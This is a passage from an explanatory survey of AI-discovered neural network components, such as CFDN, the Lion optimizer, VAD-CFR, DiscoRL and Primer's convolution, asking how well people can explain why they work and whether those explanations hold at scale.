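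For the final test, Liu, An and colleagues trained CFDN from scratch with 1.3 billion weights. They had already chosen the design, so the luck of the search couldn't inflate this result. The table shows full evaluations at both sizes, using about the same amount of computation for each pair:

| Measure | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150 million | CFDN, 150 million | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
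|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Synthetic retrieval | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval from real text | not tested | not tested | 32.52% | 33.41% |

CFDN improved perplexity in all four comparisons, and the larger CFDN model beat Gated DeltaNet-2 on all eight sets of common-sense questions. Its average gain on those sets was 1.9 points, of which BoolQ alone accounts for 0.8. The synthetic retrieval gain is less convincing, because the larger model won six of the 14 tests, lost six and tied two.

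All of these models used one random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. CFDN is still probably a slightly better language model than Gated DeltaNet-2.

The published ablations test the search process, so they don't show which part of CFDN is responsible for its performance. The best score fell from 1.04 to 0.54 when the agents had no scientific backgrounds, to 0.56 when they lost their private notes between rounds, and to 0.76 when they took turns in a fixed order. Each figure is the best of 65 to 68 noisy evaluations from a single run, so luck could account for much of the difference. In another run, the agents optimised only language modelling, and the winning design had a much better LAMBADA perplexity of 46.40 but scored only 26.73% on synthetic retrieval.

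Testing the explanation of CFDN would require training three versions of it, each with several seeds: one without the vector, one with the order reversed, and one with ρ held fixed. If the benefit comes from the shared default, removing the vector should hurt most where many values have something in common.

### Do the agents' reasons predict results?

Unlike most programs from evolutionary search, CFDN came with a written argument, because each proposal in its project had to state why a change should help and what result would count against it. Such arguments would make a design more legible if they were usually right.

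They were usually wrong about the outcome. Of the 41 designs in the main run that modified an earlier one and had complete scores for both versions, only nine scored higher than the earlier version. This is partly another selection effect, because agents tend to build on designs that have just scored well, and some of those high scores were due to luck.

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*, measured how well recorded reasons predict results. Their system, HypoExplore, designs small image classifiers and keeps a list of hypotheses, such as "adding a few vectors that summarise the whole image will help". Each hypothesis starts with a confidence of 0.5. After an experiment, language model agents judge whether the result supports it and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that strength is *w*, the confidence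 *c* changes to

*c* + 0.2*w*(1 − *c*) if the result supports the hypothesis

*c* − 0.2*wc* if it contradicts the hypothesis

Three results with full support would therefore raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.744.

Koo and colleagues then checked how often a hypothesis correctly predicted whether a new network would be more or less accurate than its parent:

| Confidence before the experiment | Correct predictions | Number of predictions |
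|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 58% | 24 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 65% | 109 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 80% | 30 |

The paper concludes that the hypotheses become more predictive as evidence accumulates. The results trend in that direction, but a standard trend test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, even if all the predictions are treated as independent.

Koo and colleagues compare these figures with a 50% chance of guessing right, which is too easy a standard. In their records, applying a hypothesis produced a better network about 62% of the time. Some of the starting networks were very poor (the ancestor of the eventual winner had an accuracy of 18.91%), so many changes would have improved them. Always predicting an improvement would have been right nearly as often as the hypotheses, which were right 67% of the time overall. Only the most confident group of predictions was clearly more accurate than that simple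 strategy, and it contains 30 predictions.

The winning network, GSTN (Global Shape Token Network), came from a less certain idea. It is a small conventional image network with a few learned vectors that collect a summary of the whole image and send it back to each position. It reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 0.9 million weights, compared with 95.4% for ResNet-18, a standard human design with 11.7 million. GSTN is based on the hypothesis that these vectors make the network rely less on texture and more on shape. Three experiments supported this hypothesis and two contradicted it, leaving its confidence at 0.601. Koo and colleagues list it among the system's confirmed findings, although their threshold for confirmation is 0.7.

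### Known parts in new arrangements

The designs so far are readable largely because people already knew their parts. Xu and colleagues traced where the ideas in ASI-Arch came from, and classified 10.1% of all 1,773 designs as new and the rest as derived from the human papers or the system's earlier experiments. Among the 105 winners, only 6.6%, or about seven, counted as new.

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents two tasks that roughly match this distinction. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents spent up to 24 hours arranging existing building blocks, such as attention layers and Mamba layers, which carry a compressed running memory. They tested small models and extrapolated the best arrangements to larger sizes. This produced 14 architectures, all of which beat Meta's Llama 3.2 design at 1 billion weights. The two best-known variants, AIRAformer-D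 and AIRAhybrid-D, improved accuracy on practical tasks by 2.4% and 3.8%.

In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms for long inputs. These fell slightly short of the best human results, coming within 2.3% on matching documents and 2.6% on classifying texts. When the agents arranged known blocks instead, they beat a strong human baseline. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern fits the low share of new ideas among ASI-Arch's winners.

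An AIRA-Compose architecture is as easy to read as a list of layers. But readers can't tell from the list, or from higher accuracy, why one order of layers should learn better than another.

CFDN comes closest to a new idea. The agents that designed it took the extra vector from Parallax, a human design that adds the missing constant term to this kind of memory. Correcting the vector before the matrix may be new in linear attention, but statisticians have long fitted an average first and then modelled what is left over.

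| Design | Known parts | What may be new | Legibility the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch's finalists | Delta rule, local paths, gates | The rules of each router | Readable, partly predictable; only the family's advantage has a plausible explanation |
| CFDN | Delta rule, gates, constant term | Correcting the vector first | Readable, with a predictable memory update; its benefit is partly explained |
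| AIRA-Compose's architectures | Attention and Mamba layers | Their order and proportions | Readable |
| GSTN | Small image network, summary vectors | The combination | Readable; the explanation is still a hypothesis |

CFDN is easier to explain than ASI-Arch's finalists, although both use familiar parts. CFDN keeps nearly all of Gated DeltaNet-2 and changes how one memory update works, so a person can calculate the consequences for a single token. The finalists add several paths and a router at once, and the router's choices depend on learned weights. A reader can tell that HierGateNet will never switch its long-range memory off completely, but not how much it will use that memory on a given sentence.

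## What if the discovered component is itself a trained network?

Every design discussed so far has been code or a formula, and any weights inside it came later, from training. A search can also return the weights themselves. Researchers have discovered training rules in both forms, so we can compare the two.

Such a rule, called an optimizer, uses gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and the simplest optimizer moves every weight a small step against its gradient. AdamW, the usual human-designed choice, also keeps an average of gradients over time, called momentum, and scales each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradients.

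### Lion, an optimizer found as code

Google researchers found the Lion optimizer without a language model. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that started from AdamW and randomly inserted, deleted or altered lines of code, using 45 mathematical functions. The search scored each program by using it to train a small network for up to 20 minutes. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs.

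By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines had no effect on the output, and software could delete them automatically. The winning program was still odd. It calculated a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote, so the researchers deleted that too. They removed an arcsine because the results were just as good without it. They also noticed that two averaging steps were really one. With *g* for the gradient, *v* for the stored average and rounded constants, the program calculated

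*a* = 0.1*g* + 0.9*v*

*v*_new = 1.1*a* − 0.1*g*

Putting the first line into the second gives *v*_new = 0.01*g* + 0.99*v*, an ordinary running average. The final rule for a weight *w* with momentum *m* is

direction = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

*w*_new = *w* − η(direction + λ*w*)

*m*_new = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The learning rate η sets the step size, and the weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero.

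Suppose *w* = 0.5, *m* = 0.2, *g* = −1, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The sum inside the sign function is 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.08, so the direction is 1. The weight falls by 0.001 × 1.5 to 0.4985, and the momentum becomes 0.188. With a gradient of −2, the sum would be −0.02 and the weight would rise to 0.5005. Any more negative gradient would give the same new weight, because the update uses only the sign of the sum.

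The rule is readable, and a single step is easy to predict. Its advantage over AdamW varies with the task. On ImageNet it raised the accuracy of one image model from 75.5% to 77.4%, but when Chen, Liang and colleagues varied the training images heavily, the gain shrank to 0.7 points. In language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, they saw no difference in perplexity between it and another standard optimizer. They suggested that the sign function adds noise, which reduces overfitting. As evidence, they reported that the image model had a higher error on its training data than with AdamW but did better on new images.

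### What Lion was really solving

A fuller theory came eight months later, in October 2023. *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues) proves that Lion minimises the loss under the condition that every weight stays between −1/λ and 1/λ, a condition nobody had put into the search.

This is partly because the sign function pushes a weight with a strength of exactly 1, while weight decay pulls it back with a strength of λ|*w*|. When |*w*| exceeds 1/λ, the pull is stronger than any push. For example, with λ = 10, the pull on a weight of 0.15 is 1.5 and the push is at most 1, so the weight shrinks. Even in the worst case, each step removes a fraction ηλ of the weight's distance from the limit 1/λ.

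It is harder to show that Lion also minimises the loss once the weights are inside the limits, because momentum can carry a weight uphill for a while. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the process runs. Apart from constants, it is

loss + *c* × the sum over all weights of (|*m*| + λ*wm*)

where *c* is positive. No term in the sum can be negative while λ|*w*| is at most 1. The loss itself may rise temporarily, but in the limit of small steps the total can't.

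The theory made predictions that the researchers could check on an image network:

- With λ = 10, all the weights should end up between −0.1 and 0.1. They did so within about 200 steps.
- With λ = 20, the limits should be −0.05 and 0.05, and without weight decay there should be none. The weights duly stayed within the narrower limits in the first case and kept growing in the second.
- Raising λ should not increase the final loss until the limits exclude the best weights. The loss began to rise only when λ passed about 0.56.

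*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) later proved that the method approaches a solution of the constrained problem at the same rate, in number of steps, as plain gradient descent on random batches of data.

The explanation also led to new designs. Replacing the sign function with another suitable function changes the condition on the weights, and Chen, Liu and colleagues worked out which function gives which condition. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) then used this theory, developed for a machine-made rule, to analyse Muon, an optimizer designed by people. With weight decay, Muon turns out to limit how far each weight matrix can stretch its input.

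The theory identifies the problem that Lion solves and predicts when weight decay will do harm. It doesn't explain why Lion beats AdamW on some image models but not on large language models, so by the standard used here Lion is only partly explained.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents a similar optimizer, found by a later evolutionary search, that also uses the sign of the update but keeps some of Adam's scaling. The paper treats this as independent evidence that using the sign works well. It also suggests that the new rule's shorter memory for past gradients may simply suit the 500-step training runs used in the search.

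### Rules for learning hidden-information games

AlphaEvolve has found code for a related job, learning to play games such as poker. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) started from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method that improves its strategy over many rounds of self-play. CFR keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, so totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. The final strategy is an average of the strategies from all the rounds.

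These rules fill in tables of probabilities and don't train networks. Like an optimizer, they still have to work on problems outside the search. The researchers scored the rules by exploitability, which measures how much players could gain by switching to their best replies. They could calculate it exactly for every game, so the scores didn't depend on a random seed, but a rule could still overfit the four games used in the search.

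AlphaEvolve's rule, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than all the human-designed rules on 15 of 18 games. Its code is long and in places pointless. When it averages the strategies, one factor gives less weight to rounds with large regrets, and the next factor partly reverses this. Another line stops the second factor from falling below 0.1, which has no effect because the factor is never less than 1. A reader can find both oddities without running the program.

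Li and colleagues then removed parts one at a time. The table converts their logarithmic scores into the typical change in exploitability, where higher is worse:

| Version | The four search games | The other 14 games |
|---|---|---|
| Without tracking how much regrets fluctuate | 7 times as high | 1.07 times |
| Without boosting positive regrets | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Without anticipating the next regrets | 11 million times | 8 times |
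| Without separate discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 times | 12 times |
| Without skipping the first 500 rounds in the average | 180,000 times | 100 times |
| Only the last three parts, simplified | 6 times | 0.76 times |

The simplified version, WOP-CFR, did worse on the search games but better on the others. Much of the extra code was therefore fitted to the search games. The 24% improvement is slightly overstated because the researchers looked at results on the other games when deciding what to keep.

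People can explain some of what remains, such as why WOP-CFR leaves the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of its average. Early strategies are poor, and those rounds would otherwise make up about an eighth of the average. Once the later strategies are nearly perfect, mistakes in that eighth can account for most of the average's error. But nothing in the design indicates how many rounds to leave out of a run of 10,000.

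Having the code also lets readers correct an explanation. Li and colleagues write that the multiplier applied to old negative regrets "rapidly decays toward zero", but in round *t* it is *t*^(−0.1)/(*t*^(−0.1) + 1), which falls only from 0.5 in the first round to 0.33 in round 1,000. Old regrets fade quickly because the rule multiplies them again in every round.

The team did the same with a second discovery, SHOR-PSRO, and found that two of its mechanisms made little difference even on the search games. They did not prove that either simplified rule converges, and all the results come from a single AlphaEvolve run. They also had to judge which parts to keep.

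### DiscoRL, a learning rule made of weights

In reinforcement learning, a human-designed update rule usually determines what the learning system, or agent, predicts, such as the total reward an action will bring, and how it changes its behaviour in response. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their *Nature* article, describes a rule called DiscoRL in which a neural network, called the meta-network, does this instead.

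The process has four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment. Besides choosing actions, it produces extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. The meta-network takes in the agent's predictions and the rewards it receives.
3. The meta-network puts out a loss for the agent's choices and predictions, and the agent's weights change to reduce it.
4. The researchers measure how well the agents perform and calculate how the meta-network's own weights should change to make them perform better.

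The meta-network started with random weights, so at first it was a random learning rule. Hundreds of agents could learn in parallel, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network.

The first version, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. The researchers applied it unchanged to ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games it had not been trained on. They also trained a second version, Disco103, on those collections as well as the Atari games, and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were new to both. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat the best existing rules or was competitive with them. It also worked for agents with far more weights and data than those used to discover it, whereas earlier optimizers made of weights had typically done poorly in much larger training runs, as Chen, Liang and colleagues point out.

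Anyone can download the meta-network's code and the weights of Disco103, but the code only defines a network that could represent many different learning rules. The rule that the search discovered is in the weights, so making the code public doesn't make that rule readable.

Oh and colleagues studied the rule by examining the extra predictions. They found that these carried information about events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and how undecided the agent would be between its actions. This shows something about what the agents learn to represent, but it falls well short of explaining the rule, because it doesn't show how the meta-network turns such predictions into a useful loss or when it would fail to do so.

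### Taking learned optimizers apart

Researchers have studied smaller learned rules in more detail. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues trained recurrent networks to act as optimizers. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called its state, from one step to the next. Each network received only the gradient of one weight at a time and returned a change to that weight.

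To see what such a network does, the researchers held its state fixed, varied the gradient and plotted the resulting parameter update. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line. A line that flattens at both ends indicates gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down, and a change in the learning rate alters its slope. The plots showed that the networks had learned all these techniques. Some had also learned a learning rate schedule, which changes the step size over time regardless of the gradients.

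The researchers also found out how the networks produced momentum. Near a resting point, small changes in the state follow nearly linear equations, and these separate into independent parts of the form

*v*_new = β*v* + α*g* + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the textbook formula for momentum. An optimizer trained on small regression problems used only one such part, and its α and β matched the best hand-tuned values. Running that part alone reproduced the optimizer's behaviour almost exactly. With more training, the optimizer began to beat momentum, so this formula no longer fully described its behaviour.

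The four problems ranged from a function of two variables to an image network with 82,250 weights. In the optimizers for three of them, one or two parts accounted for the momentum. In the optimizer for the image network, it was spread over several parts, and very large gradients led to smaller changes than moderately large ones. This reversal appeared with several random seeds, but its benefit, if any, "remains a mystery". The optimizer also seemed to give different layers different learning rates, though the researchers stress that the evidence for this is only correlational.

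The largest problem produced the optimizer that was hardest to explain. It was also the only problem with noisy gradients, so this one case can't separate the effect of size from the effect of noise. Even for the simpler optimizers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that they didn't fully understand how the mechanisms fit together. They suggested that it might be possible to extract a compact optimizer from the parts they had identified.

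Researchers have since done something similar in reinforcement learning. They trained a network to supply one function in an otherwise human-designed rule, studied what it had learned, and wrote a formula to replace it. The network's weights were an intermediate step, and the final product was again code. The formula also performed very well in simulated control tasks.

### Turning networks back into code

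A system called MIPS automates this conversion for small networks. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested it on 62 tasks with lists of whole numbers, such as adding two binary numbers. MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task perfectly. The weights usually still look random, because many different sets of weights calculate the same thing, so MIPS transforms them into a simpler equivalent set.

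Next, MIPS works out what the network's internal numbers stand for. Suppose a state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. In the network for binary addition, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. MIPS then searches for the simplest formulas that connect these whole numbers or bits, and writes them out as a Python program.

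MIPS succeeded on 32 of the 62 tasks (52%), where success meant that the program was right on every test. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. However, the benchmark included only tasks that a network had already learned perfectly, so 52% is the success rate under favourable conditions.

MIPS may become impractical for larger networks. To interpret clusters that represent *b* bits, it tries all (2^*b*)! ways of matching clusters to bit patterns, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A better search could avoid some of this work, but a rule like DiscoRL probably poses a more basic problem. It handles rewards and probabilities that vary continuously, so there may be no whole numbers to recover.

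### What designers give up, and what they get

People judged both Lion and the learned optimizers by how well they trained networks, so the type of test can't explain why Lion was easier to understand. Because Lion was written as a formula, the researchers could delete the hyperbolic cosine knowing that nothing had changed, and merge two averages with basic algebra. Chen, Liu and colleagues could also replace the sign function with a general one and prove a theorem about the resulting family. A learned optimizer is a set of weights, so people first have to work out what its parts are, usually from its behaviour near a few chosen states.

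The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Theorists had a good reason to study Lion because it was a promising general-purpose optimizer, while the learned optimizers were specialised for small problems. Having the code also doesn't guarantee an explanation, as VAD-CFR shows.

Designers still have good reasons to choose weights. A network can represent rules that would be very awkward to write as equations. It is also easier to improve, because calculus gives a useful direction of change for every weight at once, whereas a program search has to try edits and test each one. When Chen, Liang and colleagues tested more than two million random programs, even the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Oh and colleagues found that their rule kept improving as they added more, and more varied, training environments, and they expect such automated methods to play a leading part in designing future learning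 rules.

Code has advantages besides legibility. Chen, Liang and colleagues preferred programs partly because a program's length is a rough measure of its complexity, which helps to select simpler rules that are more likely to work elsewhere. Lion also needs less memory than AdamW and takes only a few lines to add to existing software. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) go further and have language models write the game strategies themselves as programs. They report that these strategies are competitive with their baselines and easier to interpret.

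It is unclear how much performance designers would lose by insisting on code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, noted a severe lack of comparisons between ways of discovering learning rules. If code performs nearly as well as weights, it is the better choice wherever people need to check or adapt a rule. If it performs much worse, designers will have a strong incentive to use weights instead, and the legibility of discovered programs will be a poor guide to the legibility of the components they build.

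## Does an explained component stay explained inside a large trained model?

Even if people can read a component as code, their explanation of it can fail inside a large network for two reasons. The component's effect may depend on the parts around it and on the size of the model. Training also fills the network with weights that nobody wrote, however clear the design is.

### Changes that help alone and hurt together

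Suppose a layer works best when its signals have a strength of 2, and its error is (strength − 2)². The signals start with a strength of 1, so the error is 1. Two engineers each find a change that doubles the strength, and either change alone reduces the error to 0. With both changes, the strength is 4 and the error rises to 4. Each engineer has a correct explanation of one change but can't tell from it what the two changes will do together.

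Published changes to the transformer interact less dramatically. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 modified transformers with a standard one by average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. In models with 1.2 billion weights, QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys before comparing them, raised the average by 0.53 percentage points. Selective Attention, which learns to play down distracting tokens, raised it by 0.45. A model with both gained only 0.23 points, although the separate gains add up to 0.98. The shortfall is about twice the standard error if every run is as noisy as the baseline, so it is probably real. At 3 billion weights, the gains were 1.4 and 1.1 points separately and 1.2 together.

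An ablation can miss such interactions because, as in the vehicle routing programs, other parts may take over when one is gone.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten optional changes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks. One of Zhao and colleagues' smaller runs took about 16 hours on eight processors, so 1,024 such runs would take nearly two years on the same hardware. The order of the layers offers far more choices. A 32-layer network in which every layer is either attention or a feed-forward layer (which processes each token separately) has 2³² possible arrangements, or about 4.3 billion (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *Composer*).

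They searched among small networks of 6 or 16 layers instead, then enlarged the best arrangements by repeating or stretching them. When they scaled down the model and its training data together in the usual proportions, the winning arrangement only slightly beat Meta's Llama 3.2 design at 1 billion weights, and its lead shrank with more training. Small synthetic puzzles were a better test.

Acun and colleagues also found that taking the most common layer type at each position among the top candidates worked better than copying the single best small network. If the exact neighbours of each layer were critical, choosing layers this way should have produced poor combinations. So the interactions between layers may be weaker than the number of arrangements suggests, although the method may also have helped by averaging out lucky scores.

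### Gains that disappear in other software or at another size

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one shared codebase, using models with about 223 million weights. Most made no meaningful difference. The changes that helped were mostly minor ones such as new activation functions, ones that added weights or computing time, or ones first developed in the same codebase.

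The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. All six who replied confirmed that the researchers had rebuilt their technique correctly. So the original gains may have depended on software or training details that nobody had thought to include in the explanation.

One of the rebuilt designs was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had found in 2019. It belonged to a group of architectures that generally did poorly in the shared codebase. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained it at five sizes. The table shows its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks:

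| Size | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The comparison isn't exact because the largest Evolved Transformer had 2.2 billion weights and the largest standard one had 2.9 billion, though the Evolved Transformer needed more computation. The small Evolved Transformer also trailed on the other two benchmarks. Still, anyone who explained the Evolved Transformer's success from the two smallest models' SuperGLUE scores would have explained an advantage that larger models didn't have.

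More recent results are similar. Of Zhao and colleagues' 19 modified transformers, six beat the baseline by more than random variation would normally produce, and only two passed a strict correction for the number of tests. One of these two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion weights with all three random seeds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the known problem that normalising signals after a feed-forward layer lets their variance grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. This explanation is plausible, but the gradients still looked normal shortly before the failure. The other modification, Softpick, trained without trouble at the larger size but fell from first place to sixth.

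Small tests were better at predicting whether a change would help at all. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights still beat the baseline, although most of these results come from single runs. Context-First DeltaNet also stayed ahead of its baseline in the larger test.

Judging a change by its loss alone can also understate the harm. One variant, Sigmoid Attention, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower.

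### How Primer's convolution got its explanation

Some components are explained well, but only years after their discovery. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used an evolutionary search, without a language model, to rewrite the transformer from basic mathematical operations. The search started from copies of the standard design and tried about 25,000 programs on models with roughly 35 million weights. The winning design, also called Primer, needed less than half the computation of the standard one to reach the same quality.

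Like Lion, the winning program contained some odd leftovers. It multiplied some internal numbers by −1.12, which had no meaningful effect, and made the queries and keys share weights, which generally hurt. A much wider feed-forward layer helped a lot at 35 million weights but less in larger models. Ablations in two codebases traced most of the gain to two changes. One squares the output of ReLU. The other adds a short convolution after the queries, keys and values, which mixes each token's numbers with those of the two tokens before it. For the key *k* of token *t*, it calculates

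*k*′ₜ = *w*₀*k*ₜ + *w*₁*k*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*k*ₜ₋₂

where every number in the key has its own three learned weights. The formula is easy to read, but So and colleagues gave no reason in the paper's main text why this mixing should help. They reported that wider convolutions did not help and sometimes hurt.

The likely reason came from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied a different question, how transformers use earlier text. Suppose a text contains "Anna Oslo" and later "Anna" again, so that "Oslo" is a sensible guess for the next word. Attention compares the query of the later "Anna" with the keys of all earlier tokens. It should find "Oslo", but that token's key describes Oslo, not Anna.

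Transformers solve this with two attention heads, the parallel units within attention layers. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, can then find the token that followed "Anna" and copy it.

A convolution on the keys does the first step without another layer. Let Anna's key be (1, 0) and Oslo's (0, 1), and let the later Anna's query be (1, 0). The match between a query and a key is the sum of the products of their entries. The last column mixes 20% of each token's own key with 80% of the previous token's, assuming that the token before the first "Anna" has nothing in common with it:

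| Earlier token | Match with ordinary keys | Match with mixed keys |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.2 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0.8 |

With mixed keys, attention goes mostly to "Oslo" and can copy it.

Olsson and colleagues tried almost exactly this by letting each head learn how much of the previous token's key to mix into the current one. This amounts to Primer's convolution applied only to the keys, over two tokens instead of three. The change let one-layer models become much better at predicting late tokens in a text than early ones, which ordinary one-layer models never did. It also made deeper models learn to do this earlier in training.

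Later experiments with similar layers support this explanation. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models to recall which value had followed a given key in a list of 32 pairs. Mamba, which has a built-in convolution that normally covers four tokens, failed almost completely when the convolution covered only the current token. Its accuracy jumped when the convolution also covered the previous token. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that even averaging neighbouring tokens with random weights worked very well. The exact weights of the convolution therefore matter much less than access to the neighbouring tokens.

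### Testing the explanation in large models

If the convolution helps by bringing in the previous tokens, it should help most in designs that have few other ways of reaching them. Allen-Zhu (2026) tested this in a later part of *Physics of Language Models* by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights. He added short convolutions, which he called Canon layers, at several points in each layer. Standard transformers and a simple form of linear attention gained the most. Gated DeltaNet gained about half as much, and Mamba2, a successor to Mamba, gained little.

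The transformers also got better at finding facts in a text. In one test, the text gave five people's birth years, scattered among 4,000 tokens from Wikipedia, and the model had to recall one of them. For models with 1.3 billion weights, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. But these transformers also used a different way of encoding word positions, which may have contributed.

The benefit of the convolutions was easy to miss in smaller experiments. When Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-weight models on 100 billion tokens, the gain in benchmark scores was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. With at least ten times as much training text, of better quality, the transformer with convolutions did better in every matched pair. At 8 billion weights, it reached the standard model's final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with about 28% less training text. In much smaller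 models, So and colleagues had seen clear gains, but they measured perplexity and had also changed the activation function.

At least two very large open models, Inkling (975 billion weights) and Marin (535 billion), now use short convolutions. Primer was not the only source of the idea in today's models, since Allen-Zhu traces the convolutions in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet to H3, a human design.

By the standard used here, Primer's convolution is now largely explained. People know what need it meets and can predict which designs will benefit. The explanation is incomplete because Canon layers also help inside feed-forward layers and on arithmetic tasks that don't require looking anything up in the text. Reaching this explanation took more than three years and depended on research that was not about Primer.

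### The delta rule's shrinking lead

The same experiments cast doubt on a more familiar and seemingly obvious explanation, that the delta rule works better than simple linear attention because it stops new associations from piling up on old ones. ASI-Arch's winners and Context-First DeltaNet are based on this rule.

Allen-Zhu compared the two after giving them the same memory size, number of weights and training data. Both already had one short convolution per layer, and he then added more. The table shows by how many percentage points the delta-rule model led on the average of 13 benchmarks:

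| Weights | Lead without extra convolutions | Lead with extra convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the extra convolutions, the two models also had nearly identical training losses. Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule had mostly been making recent tokens easier to reach, which the convolutions do directly while adding less than 0.2% more weights.

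The question isn't settled. On MMLU alone, the delta-rule model with extra convolutions still led by 1.3 points at 3 billion weights and by 1.0 at 8 billion. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate between runs but didn't repeat runs with new seeds. Still, the result shows how an explanation can describe a component correctly but be wrong about its benefit. The delta rule does correct errors in the memory, and anyone can calculate the correction for a single token, but this may not be the main reason a large trained model scores better.

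ASI-Arch's winners may have benefited from the same effect, because most of them put local paths beside the delta-rule memory. A useful test would be whether they still outperform a DeltaNet with extra convolutions.

### A human design that came without an explanation

It would be unfair to expect more of AI-designed components than of the human designs they replace. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced several feed-forward layers with gates. A standard layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. Shazeer's ReGLU layer calculates two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them together, entry by entry:

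standard layer: max(0, *xW*)

ReGLU: max(0, *xW*) × *xV*

A second matrix then turns the result into the layer's output. Because the gated version needs an extra matrix, Shazeer made it narrower to keep the number of weights equal. He compared the layers by log-perplexity, where lower is better:

| Layer | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Product of two linear parts, no activation function | 1.648 |
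| ReGLU | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU (Swish activation) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU (GELU activation) | 1.633 |

The last four layers differ from ReLU by more than repeated shorter runs differ from each other. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

In his table, the plain product, with no activation function, achieves about two thirds of GEGLU's improvement over ReLU, while GELU without a product achieves none. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the multiplication. A product lets a unit respond strongly only when two features are present together. It also makes the output grow faster. If the two numbers being multiplied are 3 and 2, doubling the input raises their product from 6 to 24, whereas ReLU's output would only double.

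Primer's other useful change fits this account. So and colleagues pointed out that squared ReLU is the same as ReGLU when *W* and *V* are equal, because max(0, *x*) × *x* is the square of ReLU. They believe it captures the benefit of gated layers with a simpler formula. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, squared ReLU scored 0.5 points higher than SwiGLU at 1.2 billion weights and 0.9 points higher at 3 billion. These are single runs, and the 0.5-point gain wasn't statistically significant after the strict correction, but squared ReLU appears to be at least as good as SwiGLU.

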